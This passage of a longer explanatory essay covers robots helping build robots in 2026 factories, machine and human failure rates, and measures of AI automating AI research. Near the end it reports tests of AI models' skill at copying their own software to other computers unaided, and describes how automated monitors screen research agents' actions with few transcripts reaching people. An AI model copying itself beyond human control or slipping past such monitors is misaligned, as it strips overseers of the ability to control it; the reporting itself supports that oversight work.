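Other designers do not attempt full closure. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates a project that begins with one rocket carrying a base station, four spider-like robots and several thousand circuit-board modules. The robots make legs, frames and covers for more robots out of asteroid material, and fit the modules from Earth inside them. In the simulation, the number of robots grows to 3,000, and they finish the frame of a space station almost five kilometres across in twelve years.

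Jensen's other 23,500 pieces of equipment contain no chips. They use eighteenth- and nineteenth-century technology, with simple mechanical programs for repetitive jobs. The design uses imports efficiently, since a few light modules control a great deal of locally made machinery. However, the number of robots cannot exceed the number of modules in the original cargo. This limit is acceptable for a project with a fixed goal, but it rules out a population of machines that maintains itself indefinitely.

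Shubov's design keeps people in charge and imports the most complicated machinery. In his "guided" factory, astronauts run the equipment on Mars, Mercury or the asteroids, while operators on Earth can run a factory on the Moon. The factory doubles its mass and power output without having to copy itself exactly. If it doubled in less than a year, it could become a large colony within two decades. It needs more operators as it grows. If the first factory needed ten, for example, 1,024 factories of the same size would need more than 10,000, unless better automation let each person supervise more machines. Without such automation, labour would limit growth in the same way as imported chips.

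Shubov chose this simpler system because he thinks nobody can say when a fully automatic one will be possible. It might come only after people have settled the solar system, and might require technology from later centuries. He and Ellery disagree more about how much unlisted work remains than about physics.

Nobody has built any of these factories, and a design on paper is better at revealing obstacles than at proving that none remain. The NASA calculations showed that a factory using all 84 industrial elements would copy itself far too slowly, and Metzger and colleagues found that their plan would take decades with ordinary 3D printers. But the estimates of mass and copying time leave out any part or process the designers overlooked. Shubov estimates that designing only the system that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, including experiments. The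 whole 1980 summer study, which also covered other uses of automation in space, took about six person-years (33 people for ten weeks).

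## Factories where robots help to build robots

In 2026 several companies presented factories in which robots help to make more robots. People designed these factories, supply their parts and still work in them. The factories are evidence of how much of the labour of making a robot other robots can already do, which is a narrower question than the one NASA asked.

### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen, opened a plant in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. It covers 14,000 square metres and mainly makes two families of industrial robot, the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. UBTECH plans a capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, with a finished robot leaving the line every ten minutes. The company describes its method as using robots to build robots.

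The Cruzr robots mostly handle materials. According to 张 and 刘 (2026), in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, they unload and stack pallets, feed parts to the line and carry them around the building, using 3D vision to adjust for boxes that have shifted. Final assembly uses other equipment. Collaborative arms (robot arms that can work beside people), driverless carts and rotating work tables help to put the robots together, and power-assisted manipulators support heavy parts. A separate system feeds and tightens the screws. Each robot has more than 2,000 of them, in over 50 sizes.

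Reports differ on how many people still work in the factory. Exame's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a fábrica chinesa* (2026) reports that the machines work together under little or no human supervision. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots"* (2026) describes them as working alongside human staff, and Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that specialised automation and human workers still do much of the precision assembly. Both descriptions could be true of different parts of the building. The Latvian news site MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own.

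Nearly everything in these reports comes from UBTECH. In *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, Kanchwala traces the announcement to the company's account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. UBTECH also supplied the photographs for 张 and 刘's article. None of the reports includes an outside measurement of the plant's work.

### What one robot every ten minutes means

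The two headline figures are consistent with each other:

10,000 robots × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 1,670 hours ≈ 208 eight-hour shifts

One shift on 208 days a year would therefore be enough. Exame assumes two shifts, which would leave more time for stoppages. Running at the same pace day and night all year, the line would make about 52,600 robots, so it doesn't need to run overnight to reach the planned capacity.

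The ten minutes are the time between one finished robot and the next, not the time each robot takes to build. Every robot goes through more than four hours of tests, so at full pace at least 24 robots must be under test at once. If each screw took five seconds, driving 2,000 screws per robot would take almost three hours, and the line would need about 17 screwdriving stations working in parallel to keep up. A company can shorten the interval by adding stations, staffed by people or robots. The interval is also not a doubling time, because customers buy the finished robots, which do not go on to build more factories.

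The figures published since the opening do not give the plant's own output. In *화웨이 잠시 비켜! 선전의 새 간판기업 유비테크*, 최 reports hearing at UBTECH's showroom in October 2026 that the first of its fourth-generation industrial robots had shipped in late September from a factory, presumably Liuzhou, with a target of 10,000 a year. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm Counterpoint Research that makers shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter. UBTECH's 19.8% share comes to about 3,200, but that figure covers all its models, including robots built to interact with visitors, and the new plant was open for less than three weeks of that quarter.

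UBTECH was already making robots in Liuzhou, and GeekWeek's *Jeden robot co 10 minut. Chiny uruchomiły fabrykę, która produkuje je masowo* reports that the company took about six months to build its first thousand Walker S2s, finishing in December 2025. The new plant would have to work five times as fast. UBTECH would also need many more customers. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 45 a year earlier, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*. At one every ten minutes, the new plant could make that many in about 19 shifts.

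High output alone would not show that robots did the work. UBTECH's rival AgiBot says it had built a total of 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but a factory staffed entirely by people could build that many.

### Three measures

The phrase "robots building robots" fits a factory where one robot carries boxes as well as it fits one with no people in it. Three measures would tell such factories apart:

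1. the share of labour hours that robots do
2. the share of a robot's value that the factory makes on site
3. who repairs the line when it breaks down

A factory can score well on one measure and badly on the others. If robots assembled kits of finished parts with no human help, the factory would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. It would have replaced its assembly workers but would still depend on suppliers as much as before.

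### Who does the work

Robots' share of the labour should be measured by the time a person would have needed for the same work, because robots are often slower than people. Suppose that a robot takes 100 hours of human work to build, and that other robots take over 20 of those hours at 35% of a person's speed. The robots then work for about 57 hours and people for 80. By hours worked, the robots do 42% of the labour, although they have relieved people of only 20% of it.

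The correction matters because UBTECH's robots are reportedly less efficient than human workers. In the company's first industrial trial, in July 2024, a Walker S Lite moved materials in a car factory at 20% of human efficiency, according to China Daily (2025). In January 2026, UBTECH said the later Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. A guide in the showroom told 최 that the figure was 30 to 40%, and expected robots to come close to human productivity in three to five years. These figures may be for different tasks, and none is for the Cruzr robots that work in Liuzhou.

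Robots can keep up with a production line if the job is narrow enough. According to a BMW report cited by MixNews, Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI, placed metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina and contributed to more than 30,000 cars over ten months. Loading parts is much the same job whether the product is a car or a robot, so the robots that help build robots in Liuzhou are doing ordinary factory work.

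The American company 1X divides the work in a similar way at its factory in Hayward, California, where it makes a household robot called Neo. The factory has 200 employees and covers 5,400 square metres. TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* describes a three-minute company video in which a large workforce assembles the robots while Neos carry, sort and gather parts. The video is the only source for this division of work, and TechRadar thought that its last scene, in which an engineer checks tolerances alone, was clearly staged. If 1X also published its output, a rise in robots built per employee might indicate that Neos were doing more of the work, though buying more ready-made parts would also raise that figure.

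Agile Robots, a German company, has taken robots further into assembly at its Munich factory. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, reports that robots there assemble other robots, including a humanoid called Agile ONE, while people still work on the hands and do the final assembly. Agile also makes factory arms, so some of the robots could be assembling machines of their own kind. That would be closer to copying than a Cruzr delivering parts for a Walker. The jobs left to people are important, however, because a humanoid needs good hands to replace the people who now build it. The company aims to ship thousands of units in 2026.

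The Chinese carmaker XPeng is at an earlier stage with its humanoid, IRON. 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* reports that XPeng's chief executive said on 25 November 2026 that the first mass-produced robots would go on trial in some of the company's own shops in early 2027, with a launch for outside business customers in the second quarter. This delivery schedule gives no basis for estimating how much of the production work robots will do.

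### Where the value comes from

The share of value made on site is a rough measure of a factory's closure. It should be calculated from costs rather than prices, because prices include profit. UBTECH's gross margin across all its products was 44.7% in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). If the calculation used prices, almost half of a typical product's value would count as made on site even if UBTECH bought every part and only packed the box.

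The published figures for the Liuzhou plant include no cost breakdown, but much of the robots' value probably comes from parts made elsewhere. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, sensors and electronics among the parts that China's wider industry can supply. Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi* reports that a UBTECH vice-president called mass production inseparable from the Chinese supply chain.

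UBTECH says that over 93% of the supply chain for its Walker S3, announced on 29 November 2026, is Chinese, according to IT之家's *优必选发布全新一代工业人形机器人 Walker S3，供应链全链条国产化率超 93%*. This sounds like a measure of closure, but like Friedman's example of American industry, it describes a country rather than a single factory. The figure is also given without a unit, so the remaining 7% could be a few cheap fittings or the most expensive components in the robot.

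1X appears to make more of its own parts at its Hayward factory. Its video shows lathes and computer-controlled machine tools cutting key components, and machines weaving the robot's fabric covering. It also shows a graphics processor from Nvidia, the American chip designer, being installed, so 1X still buys the part that is hardest to make.

### Who repairs the line

UBTECH advertises its robots' ability to change their own batteries more than any other capacity. The Walker S2 carries two batteries. It walks to a charging station and replaces one while running on the other, which the company says takes about three minutes. 최 watched a robot do this in the showroom. Changing its own batteries lets a robot work long days. At 35% of human speed, a robot that worked for 24 hours would do about as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

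Changing a flat battery is upkeep rather than repair, because the battery is not damaged. Replacing a failed battery would count as repair, but the robot would need a supply of new ones. HK01's *優必選UBTECH發布Walker S3人形機械人 8小時續航30秒極速換電* gives the Walker S3's batteries a life of 3,000 charging cycles. If each cycle powers eight hours of work, the maximum UBTECH claims, a set lasts 24,000 hours, or less than three years of continuous use.

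The Walker S3 is also easier to repair than earlier models. Its arms and hands detach quickly, and UBTECH claims that this cuts repair time by 76%, which would reduce an hour's work to about 14 minutes. Detachable parts like these might one day let one robot replace another's broken arm, but the figure measures only how long a repair takes, not whether a person or a robot does it. According to MixNews, the Walker S2 changes its own batteries but still needs servicing and repair.

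Repairing the robots would be only part of the job. The line also includes screwdriving stations, assembly arms, carts, test equipment and scheduling software, and a jammed screw feeder can stop production even when every humanoid is working. None of the accounts of Liuzhou, Hayward or Munich describes robots repairing this equipment. Kiến Thức notes that UBTECH has not fully published how long its robots run without stopping, how often people have to intervene, or what maintenance costs. In a laboratory test of loading and unloading, one of the company's research systems succeeded in 75% of attempts, so a person or another machine would have to deal with the remaining quarter.

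A log of who cleared each stoppage would be enough to determine the third measure. UBTECH could probably produce one for the Liuzhou plant, since the company says the plant's management software already stores the data from every screw.

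## Failure records: whether robots age, and whether people can be repaired

A log of stoppages would also show whether a plant's robots break down more often as they get older. Engineers and actuaries both measure ageing by the hazard rate, the chance of failing soon given survival so far. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, reliability theory began as a way for nineteenth-century insurers to set premiums for ships and lives, so it applies to both machines and people.

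### Hazard rates that stay flat and hazard rates that rise

The estimated hazard rate for a month is the share of machines still working at the start of the month that fail during it. If 500 robots begin their thirteenth month and five of them fail, the hazard rate at that age is 1% a month, however many robots failed earlier.

The simplest hazard rate is constant. A machine with a 1% chance of failing for good in any year has a mean life of 100 years, because the mean is one divided by the rate. About half of these machines have failed by year 69 (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5), and about 37% are still running at year 100. The mean is higher than the halfway point because a few machines last for centuries. Every surviving machine, however old, has an average of 100 years left.

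People are different. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that the death rate of adults rises by a fixed percentage with each year of age:

death rate at age t = α × e^(β × t)

Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, fit this formula to American men in the years 2010 to 2019, with α = 0.000058 and β = 0.085. With these values, the death rate doubles every 8.2 years (0.693 ÷ 0.085) and is about 0.17% a year at age 40, 1% at 60 and 5% at 80.

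A man of 60 therefore has about the same hazard rate as the machine. If his rate stayed at 1%, he would have an even chance of living another 69 years, but because it keeps doubling, that falls to 23 years.

The formula fits American men well from about 40 onwards. Researchers disagree about whether the rise in death rates slows after 80, and *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes some of the low death rates reported at great ages to faulty records. Kirkwood (2015) says in *Deciphering death* that scientists no longer regard Gompertz's formula as a universal law, since other species and very old people can follow other patterns. The formula puts the death rate of men at 100 near 28% a year, and even if the rate stopped rising there, half of them would die within two and a half years.

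The hazard rate of many products is high at both ends of life, a pattern engineers call a bathtub curve. NIST describes a few weeks or months in which badly made items fail, then a long flat period, then a rise as materials wear out. In *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, Collins and Huzurbazar note that critics find the curve unrealistic and that many engineers treat it as a goal. The human curve has almost no flat period. Death rates fall from birth until about age ten, then begin to climb.

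The shape of the curve determines how many years a lower risk of death adds. Halving the machine's hazard rate would double its mean life to 200 years, but halving the human death rate at every age would give a young adult only about eight more years, because it would delay the rise by just the time the rate takes to double. People of 68 would have the death rate that people of 60 have now.

### Parts that wear out

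Engineers often describe the life of a part with a formula called the Weibull distribution:

chance of failure by time t = 1 − e^(−(t/τ)^k)

The timescale τ is the time by which 63% of parts have failed, and the shape k determines whether a part ages. The hazard rate rises with use if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1.

NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump whose lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a characteristic life, τ, of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of the pumps fail in the first five years. By the same formula, 48% of the survivors fail in the next five.

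Some real parts age much faster than that. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) describes particle accelerator components that hardly failed for about 200 weeks and then failed at an increasing rate, with a shape of 6.1. The robots that fetch cartridges in large tape libraries are at the other extreme. *A Data-Assisted Reliability Model for Carrier-Assisted Cold Data Storage Systems* (2019) puts their shape at 0.76 and their mean life at about 580,000 exchanges.

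| Item | Shape (k) | Change in hazard rate when time in use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-library robots | 0.76 | Falls by 15% |
| Fuel pumps (NIST's example) | 1.5 | Rises by 41% |
| Accelerator components | 6.1 | Becomes 34 times as high |

The tape robots' hazard rate could have fallen without any robot getting sturdier with use. Suppose that half the robots in a group have a hazard rate of 20% a year and the other half 2%, and that neither kind ages. The group's average rate starts at 11%. After ten years most of the weak robots have failed, and the average is less than 5%. If the sturdy robots were slowly wearing out, the loss of the weak ones could hide it for years. The paper describes the tape robots as equal in quality, but small differences between them would be hard to rule out.

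Most parts of a walking or lifting robot age. Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve* says that transmission bearings eventually fail, however well they are made. Gears wear too. *Optimal preventive maintenance scheduling for wind turbines under condition monitoring* (2021) includes a Swedish wind farm where 16 turbines had eight gearbox failures in 137 months, or about one for every 23 years of turbine operation. The study describes that number as unusually high. Turbine gearboxes are much larger than a robot's, but they fail for similar mechanical reasons. Batteries lose capacity with each charge.

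The evidence on chips is less clear. Reliability Analytics says that semiconductors have almost no short-term wear-out and questions whether mostly electronic equipment ever reaches the wear-out phase at the end of the bathtub curve. *Reliability terminology*, by the chipmaker Texas Instruments, includes a final phase in which the failure rate of chips rises exponentially. Both can be right if owners usually discard equipment before its chips wear out. A machine meant to run for centuries would reach that phase many times.

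### Replacing every part as it fails

A machine made of ageing parts need not age if it gets a new part whenever one fails. A hazard rate applies to things that fail once, so for a machine that goes back to work after each breakdown, NIST uses the repair rate, which is the number of breakdowns per year.

Collins and Huzurbazar review a theorem that R. F. Drenick published in 1960 about a machine that stops if any one of its parts fails. If the machine has many parts, each fails rarely and independently of the others, and failed parts are replaced immediately, then breakdowns eventually come at a constant average rate, almost regardless of how the parts age. That rate is the sum, over all the parts, of one divided by the part's mean life.

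This happens because the ages of the parts become mixed. A machine might have 1,000 parts that last ten years on average, with about two-thirds of them failing between their eighth and twelfth years. Few parts fail at first because all of them are new, and then a wave of failures arrives around year ten. The replacements start at different times and last for different periods, so the second wave is broader, and the third broader still. After fifty years the repair rate stays within about 5% of its long-run average, because the machine by then has much the same mixture of new, middle-aged and old parts at any moment.

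That long-run average is 100 breakdowns a year:

1,000 parts ÷ 10 years = 100 replacements a year

A part would fail about every three and a half days for as long as the machine exists. Over fifty years, it would use about 5,000 spare parts, enough for five more machines. If each replacement took four hours, the machine would be idle for 400 hours a year. Without repairs, it would have a 15% chance of getting through a week and practically none of getting through a month. A repair rate can therefore be constant but high. To break down only once a year, the same machine would need parts that lasted 1,000 years on average, or built-in spares to take over from failed parts.

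Replacing worn parts also uses capacity that a factory needs to copy itself. NASA's lunar factory would have about a million parts and would make that many in a working year to build its copy. If parts lasted ten working years on average, it would need about 100,000 replacements a year, a tenth of its workshop's output. If they lasted only one working year, replacements would take up the whole output. A factory can grow only if its parts last longer, on average, than it takes to make a full set.

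In simulations by Collins and Huzurbazar, ten parts were enough to produce a nearly constant failure rate in one case, but a mixture of different kinds of part needed more. They think the theorem suits the pipework of nuclear power stations, which can run to more than 40 miles in thousands of sections. They leave open how far it depends on perfect repair, since some repairs, like the patch on an old engine, leave a machine "bad as old".

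Parts can also damage one another. A worn bearing lets a shaft vibrate, and the vibration wears the gears. Some parts are also hard to replace. If mechanics replace 990 of a robot's 1,000 parts but never the frame and the wiring, the robot will still age as fast as the frame and wiring do.

### What the records of working robots show

A good test of whether robots age would follow thousands of identical robots from installation to final failure, recording every repair. Such records are scarce. *Results of the Survey* (2017) asked people who work with robots about failures, partly because actual failure rates are rarely available. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* analyses seven years of maintenance data from a car plant, long enough to look for a trend, but it assumes a constant failure rate from the start, so its results cannot show whether the robots aged.

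More recent data come from the French carmaker Renault. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026) tested a way of detecting wear, using up to three years of records from 21 robots in a fleet of about 5,000. Five of the 21 had confirmed mechanical failures, but that proportion doesn't give the failure rate of the whole fleet.

The method uses the difference between the turning force commanded at each joint and the force the joint actually produces. During a healthy period, the program records which combinations of three readings occur. Later it counts how often new combinations appear. On one joint of a robot that failed, the readings before the failure had drifted into combinations absent from its first three months. This is direct evidence that at least some robots deteriorate gradually before they break. Early warning also makes replacement easier, because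 a maintenance crew (or another robot) could change the joint before it fails. For now the alarm goes to human engineers, who have to work out what is wrong.

Few stoppages come from broken parts. The Robot Report, a trade publication, attributes only about 20% of the stoppages in a robot cell (a robot with the equipment around it) to the robot itself. A quarter of those, or about one stoppage in twenty, come from broken parts such as gears or bearings, although these take longer to fix.

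More is known about how long robots stay in service, but even that is partly an assumption. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics, estimates the number of industrial robots in use by assuming that each is withdrawn after 12 years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be closer, while Müller expects recent low-cost robots to last less than five. The federation will keep using 12 years because, he says, observing the real stock of robots worldwide is not feasible.

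None of these figures measures ageing. A car company may scrap a working robot because it is changing its models, or refurbish a worn one because a new one costs too much. Figures for processors have the same problem. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. But data centres also replace working processors when newer ones do more for the same electricity, so this may not be the age at which the chips fail.

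Humanoid robots have not been in use long enough to show whether they age. UBTECH finished its first thousand Walker S2s in December 2025, so a wear-out problem that begins in a robot's sixth year would not have appeared yet. Records from older kinds of robot offer limited help. *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve* proposes a method for predicting industrial robot failures from past failures, but says the method cannot be used for new products.

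Reliable robots would be even harder to judge. According to NIST, the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures, so a test in which five of ten items fail is more informative than one in which two of 1,000 fail. With five failures, the uncertainty is roughly 45% of the estimate, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. To show that the failure rate stays constant as robots age, an engineer needs enough failures at every age, including old age. A maker that advertises a robot as non-ageing after three years of sales could not yet have the data to prove it.

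### What spare parts cannot fix

The replacement theorem assumes that an identical part is always available. But manufacturers stop making parts, and chips go out of production especially quickly. If 1,000 robots each use one processor of the same type, and it lasts six years on average, they need about 167 replacements a year. A century's supply would be almost 17,000 chips, some of which might deteriorate in storage. The alternative is for engineers to redesign the robot's circuit board around a newer processor and adapt the software to it.

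Knowledge can also be lost. AI Impacts argues that much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips is held by engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. As long as chip plants depend on these engineers, human ageing indirectly affects robots, because their supply of spare parts depends on people training successors before they retire. Machines could avoid this by learning the skills themselves, but human-level dexterity would not be enough, since most people have it and can't make chips. AI Impacts stresses that machines would have to practise the skills in real plants to be sure they had learned them.

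Software does not wear out, since a program copied correctly is the same program after a century, but it can become less useful. A long-running program may gradually fill its memory until someone restarts it. Someone may discover a security flaw, or the program may rely on an online service that has closed. The robot's surroundings can also change. *Results of the Survey* draws attention to the gap between the situations developers intend a robot for and those it actually works in. A delivery robot with a ten-year-old map may take wrong turns because the streets have changed, even though its software is intact.

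Lastly, a fire or a fall can destroy more parts than anyone would bother to replace. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year at every age, the machine has the constant hazard rate described earlier. It lasts until an accident like this happens or its supplies run out, and spare parts determine how often it breaks down before then.

### What a backup preserves

If a robot falls off a ship, its owner can load a backup of its software into another robot of the same model. It contains the control program and whatever the robot had learned and stored when the backup was made. With nightly backups, a robot destroyed at a random moment loses half a day of learning on average.

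A software backup does not preserve the robot's body. The new robot's joints will have slightly different friction and its cameras will point in slightly different directions, so it will need to be recalibrated. The backup also needs a suitable body to run on, and if the model is out of production, the backup is useless until someone adapts it to another model. A backup therefore keeps the software from being lost with one body, but using it again still depends on a factory that can supply another.

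Stored copies are also vulnerable. Suppose a company keeps three copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But a single event, such as a cyberattack, might delete them all. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 a year, it is a thousand times more likely than three separate losses, and a fourth copy exposed to the same attack would hardly help. A backup may also contain a hidden error, which will return when the backup is restored.

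In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky saw this as a basic difference between computers and animals. He observed that many computers keep unused copies of their most important programs and regularly check that they are intact. No animal has anything similar for its whole body. Genes contain no map of which cells belong where, so the body has nothing to compare itself with when it makes large repairs. Minsky suggested that evolution could not have produced perfect error correction, because such correction would have stopped the mutations that allow a species to adapt.

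### Spare parts for people

It is plainly false that people cannot be repaired. Skin and bone heal without help, which few robots can match outside a laboratory. Surgeons replace hips and knees routinely, and more than half of artificial hips last 25 years. They also transplant kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs. Minsky expected medicine to replace most of the body eventually, on the grounds that hearts are pumps and bones are beams. (He went on to propose replacing the brain as well.)

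Spare parts for people have much the same limits as spare parts for machines. Most transplanted organs come from living or dead donors, and there are too few donated organs. Recipients usually have to take drugs for life to stop their immune system from attacking the new organ. An artificial hip wears out, and a second operation is harder than the first.

Replacing one part also does little to the overall death rate. Suppose that one organ causes a quarter of all deaths at every adult age, and that surgeons could give everyone a perfect substitute. Death rates would fall by 25%, but since they double every 8.2 years, they would be back at their old level about 3.4 years later. Someone dying of heart failure can gain far more, but the population would go on ageing at the same speed.

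People do not settle to a constant failure rate as Drenick's machine does, partly because most human parts are never replaced and partly because the parts are not independent. Flietner and colleagues model the body as a network of health indicators, such as blood pressure, each of which is either healthy or damaged. An indicator's rate of damage rises exponentially with the share of its neighbours that are damaged, and its rate of recovery falls. In the model, a person dies when two especially well-connected indicators are both damaged.

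The model can explain why the death rate rises exponentially even though molecular damage in the body builds up at a roughly steady pace. If the share of damaged neighbours grows steadily, and the risk depends exponentially on that share, the risk will grow exponentially with time. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* also derives Gompertz's law from the way parts of an organism depend on one another. If these models are right, a new organ would deteriorate faster in an old body than in a young one, because its neighbours would be in poor condition. Surgeons would have to replace many parts at about the same time to get the full benefit of any of them.

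### Treatments aimed at ageing itself

Some researchers want to slow the damage throughout the body instead, and trials in people have had modest results so far. In the American CALERIE trial, healthy adults aimed to eat 25% less for two years and managed about 12%. A blood test that estimates the pace of ageing from chemical marks on DNA showed a slowing of 2 to 3%, while two other DNA-based tests showed no clear change. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 people completed 48 weeks on a placebo or one of two low weekly doses of rapamycin, a drug that lengthens the lives of mice. The main outcome, the amount of fat around their organs, did not change significantly. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain.

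Neither trial shows that a treatment changed the human hazard rate, and both were too small to show it. NIST describes the same difficulty in testing reliable machines. The formula for American men predicts about 15 deaths in two years among 500 men aged 65. If a treatment prevented a fifth of them, a treated group of 500 would have about 12, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Researchers therefore measure things that change sooner, such as muscle or marks on DNA, without knowing how well these predict later deaths.

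Slower ageing would be even harder to detect than fewer deaths. If a drug made the death rate double every nine years instead of every 8.2, the death rate of people who took it would be less than 2% below everyone else's after two years, and about 15% below after twenty. To distinguish this drug from one that only prevents heart attacks, a trial would have to last for decades or study a very large number of people.

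No known law requires living things to age. Minsky mentions species of fish, tortoise and lobster whose death rates do not appear to rise with age. He still thought ageing was probably inevitable in all organisms, because cells make random chemical mistakes in too many ways for any simple repair system to catch. These animals show that a body can delay the rise in death rate for a long time, but they do not provide a treatment for ageing.

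### Why the brain is the hard case

A patient who needs a new hip can use any hip that fits, but Minsky pointed out that a person who exchanged their brain for another would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity. A robot's owner can copy what the robot has learned to a new computer, but nobody can read out the contents of a human brain, which has on the order of a hundred trillion connections between its cells.

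Partial replacement might avoid the problem. Minsky suggested transplanting cultured fetal cells into worn areas of the brain. The new tissue would hold no knowledge at first, but he guessed that the brain stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so the remaining tissue might retrain the new cells. This would work only if the tissue was replaced slowly enough and the damage was not everywhere at once. It would help least with diseases that destroy memories across much of the brain before anyone notices.

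The brain would also limit the benefit of replacing everything else. If brain ageing accounted for a tenth of deaths at every adult age, and medicine prevented the other nine-tenths, people of 87 would have the death rate that people of 60 have now, but the rate would still double with every 8.2 years of age.

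## Measurements of machines improving their own software and hardware

Because programs are easy to copy, engineers can back them up and can also spread an improvement in one robot's program to every robot of the same model. Machines can help improve software and hardware in three ways, which news reports often fail to distinguish. A robot can learn from its own work, AI systems can help researchers build the next AI systems, and programs can design better chips or robot bodies. Progress in one doesn't necessarily help the others. For example, a warehouse robot can get better at gripping parcels without improving the design of its hand.

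### Robots that learn from their own work

A learning robot attempts a task and records what its cameras saw and how its joints moved. A person or a separate program has to label each attempt as a success or a failure. A training program then adjusts the robot's control program to make the actions that led to success more likely.

In November 2025 the American robotics company Physical Intelligence reported results from a method that trains robots on human demonstrations, corrections from human operators and the robots' own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso drinks, learning from their own attempts more than doubled the robots' successes per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. The company ran these tests itself, and the method still relies on people.

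Robots can also pool their experience. In one eight-hour day, 1,000 robots collect 8,000 hours of experience, about as much as a person gets in four years of full-time work. Much of it will be repetitive, since the thousandth robot to lift the same box adds little to what the first ten recorded. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* extends the idea to office work and describes a hypothetical company whose AI workers share everything any one of them learns.

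People normally decide when to copy a program and where to run it. The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models on the skills they would need to copy their own software to other computers without help, and has found that the models are improving at many of these skills. A program that succeeded would still depend on computers that people built.

### How much AI research AI systems now do

To build a new AI model, researchers choose ideas, write code, run experiments and train the model on large amounts of data. Agents, which are AI programs that work through a task in many steps, can now do much of the coding and testing. If agents help produce a better model, and that model makes a better agent, the model after that may arrive sooner.

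Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an index in September 2026 of how far AI has automated its AI research. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI had automated it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 involves no person. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5.

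The index measures who does the work, not its quality or speed. Anthropic based it on its own models' ratings of internal records, including staff messages. Generous ratings would raise the figure, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the records.

People supervise this work, but machines already do most of the checking. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before they took it. Mint reports that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people received about 50 of them.

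OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

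By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked. In an October 2026 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that agents ran for six times as many hours as the employees directing them worked. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), these hours measure computing and tool use rather than proven output. In some teams, reading everything the agents produced could have taken more than half the working week.

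The agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without these waits, they could work up to five times as long in the same session. Companies could shorten the waits by letting agents make more decisions themselves, but they would have to accept more decisions that no person had checked.

### How much faster the research goes

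Public tests measure what a model can do, but Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that they cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside AI companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

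METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, produced the most detailed outside assessment of a single company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

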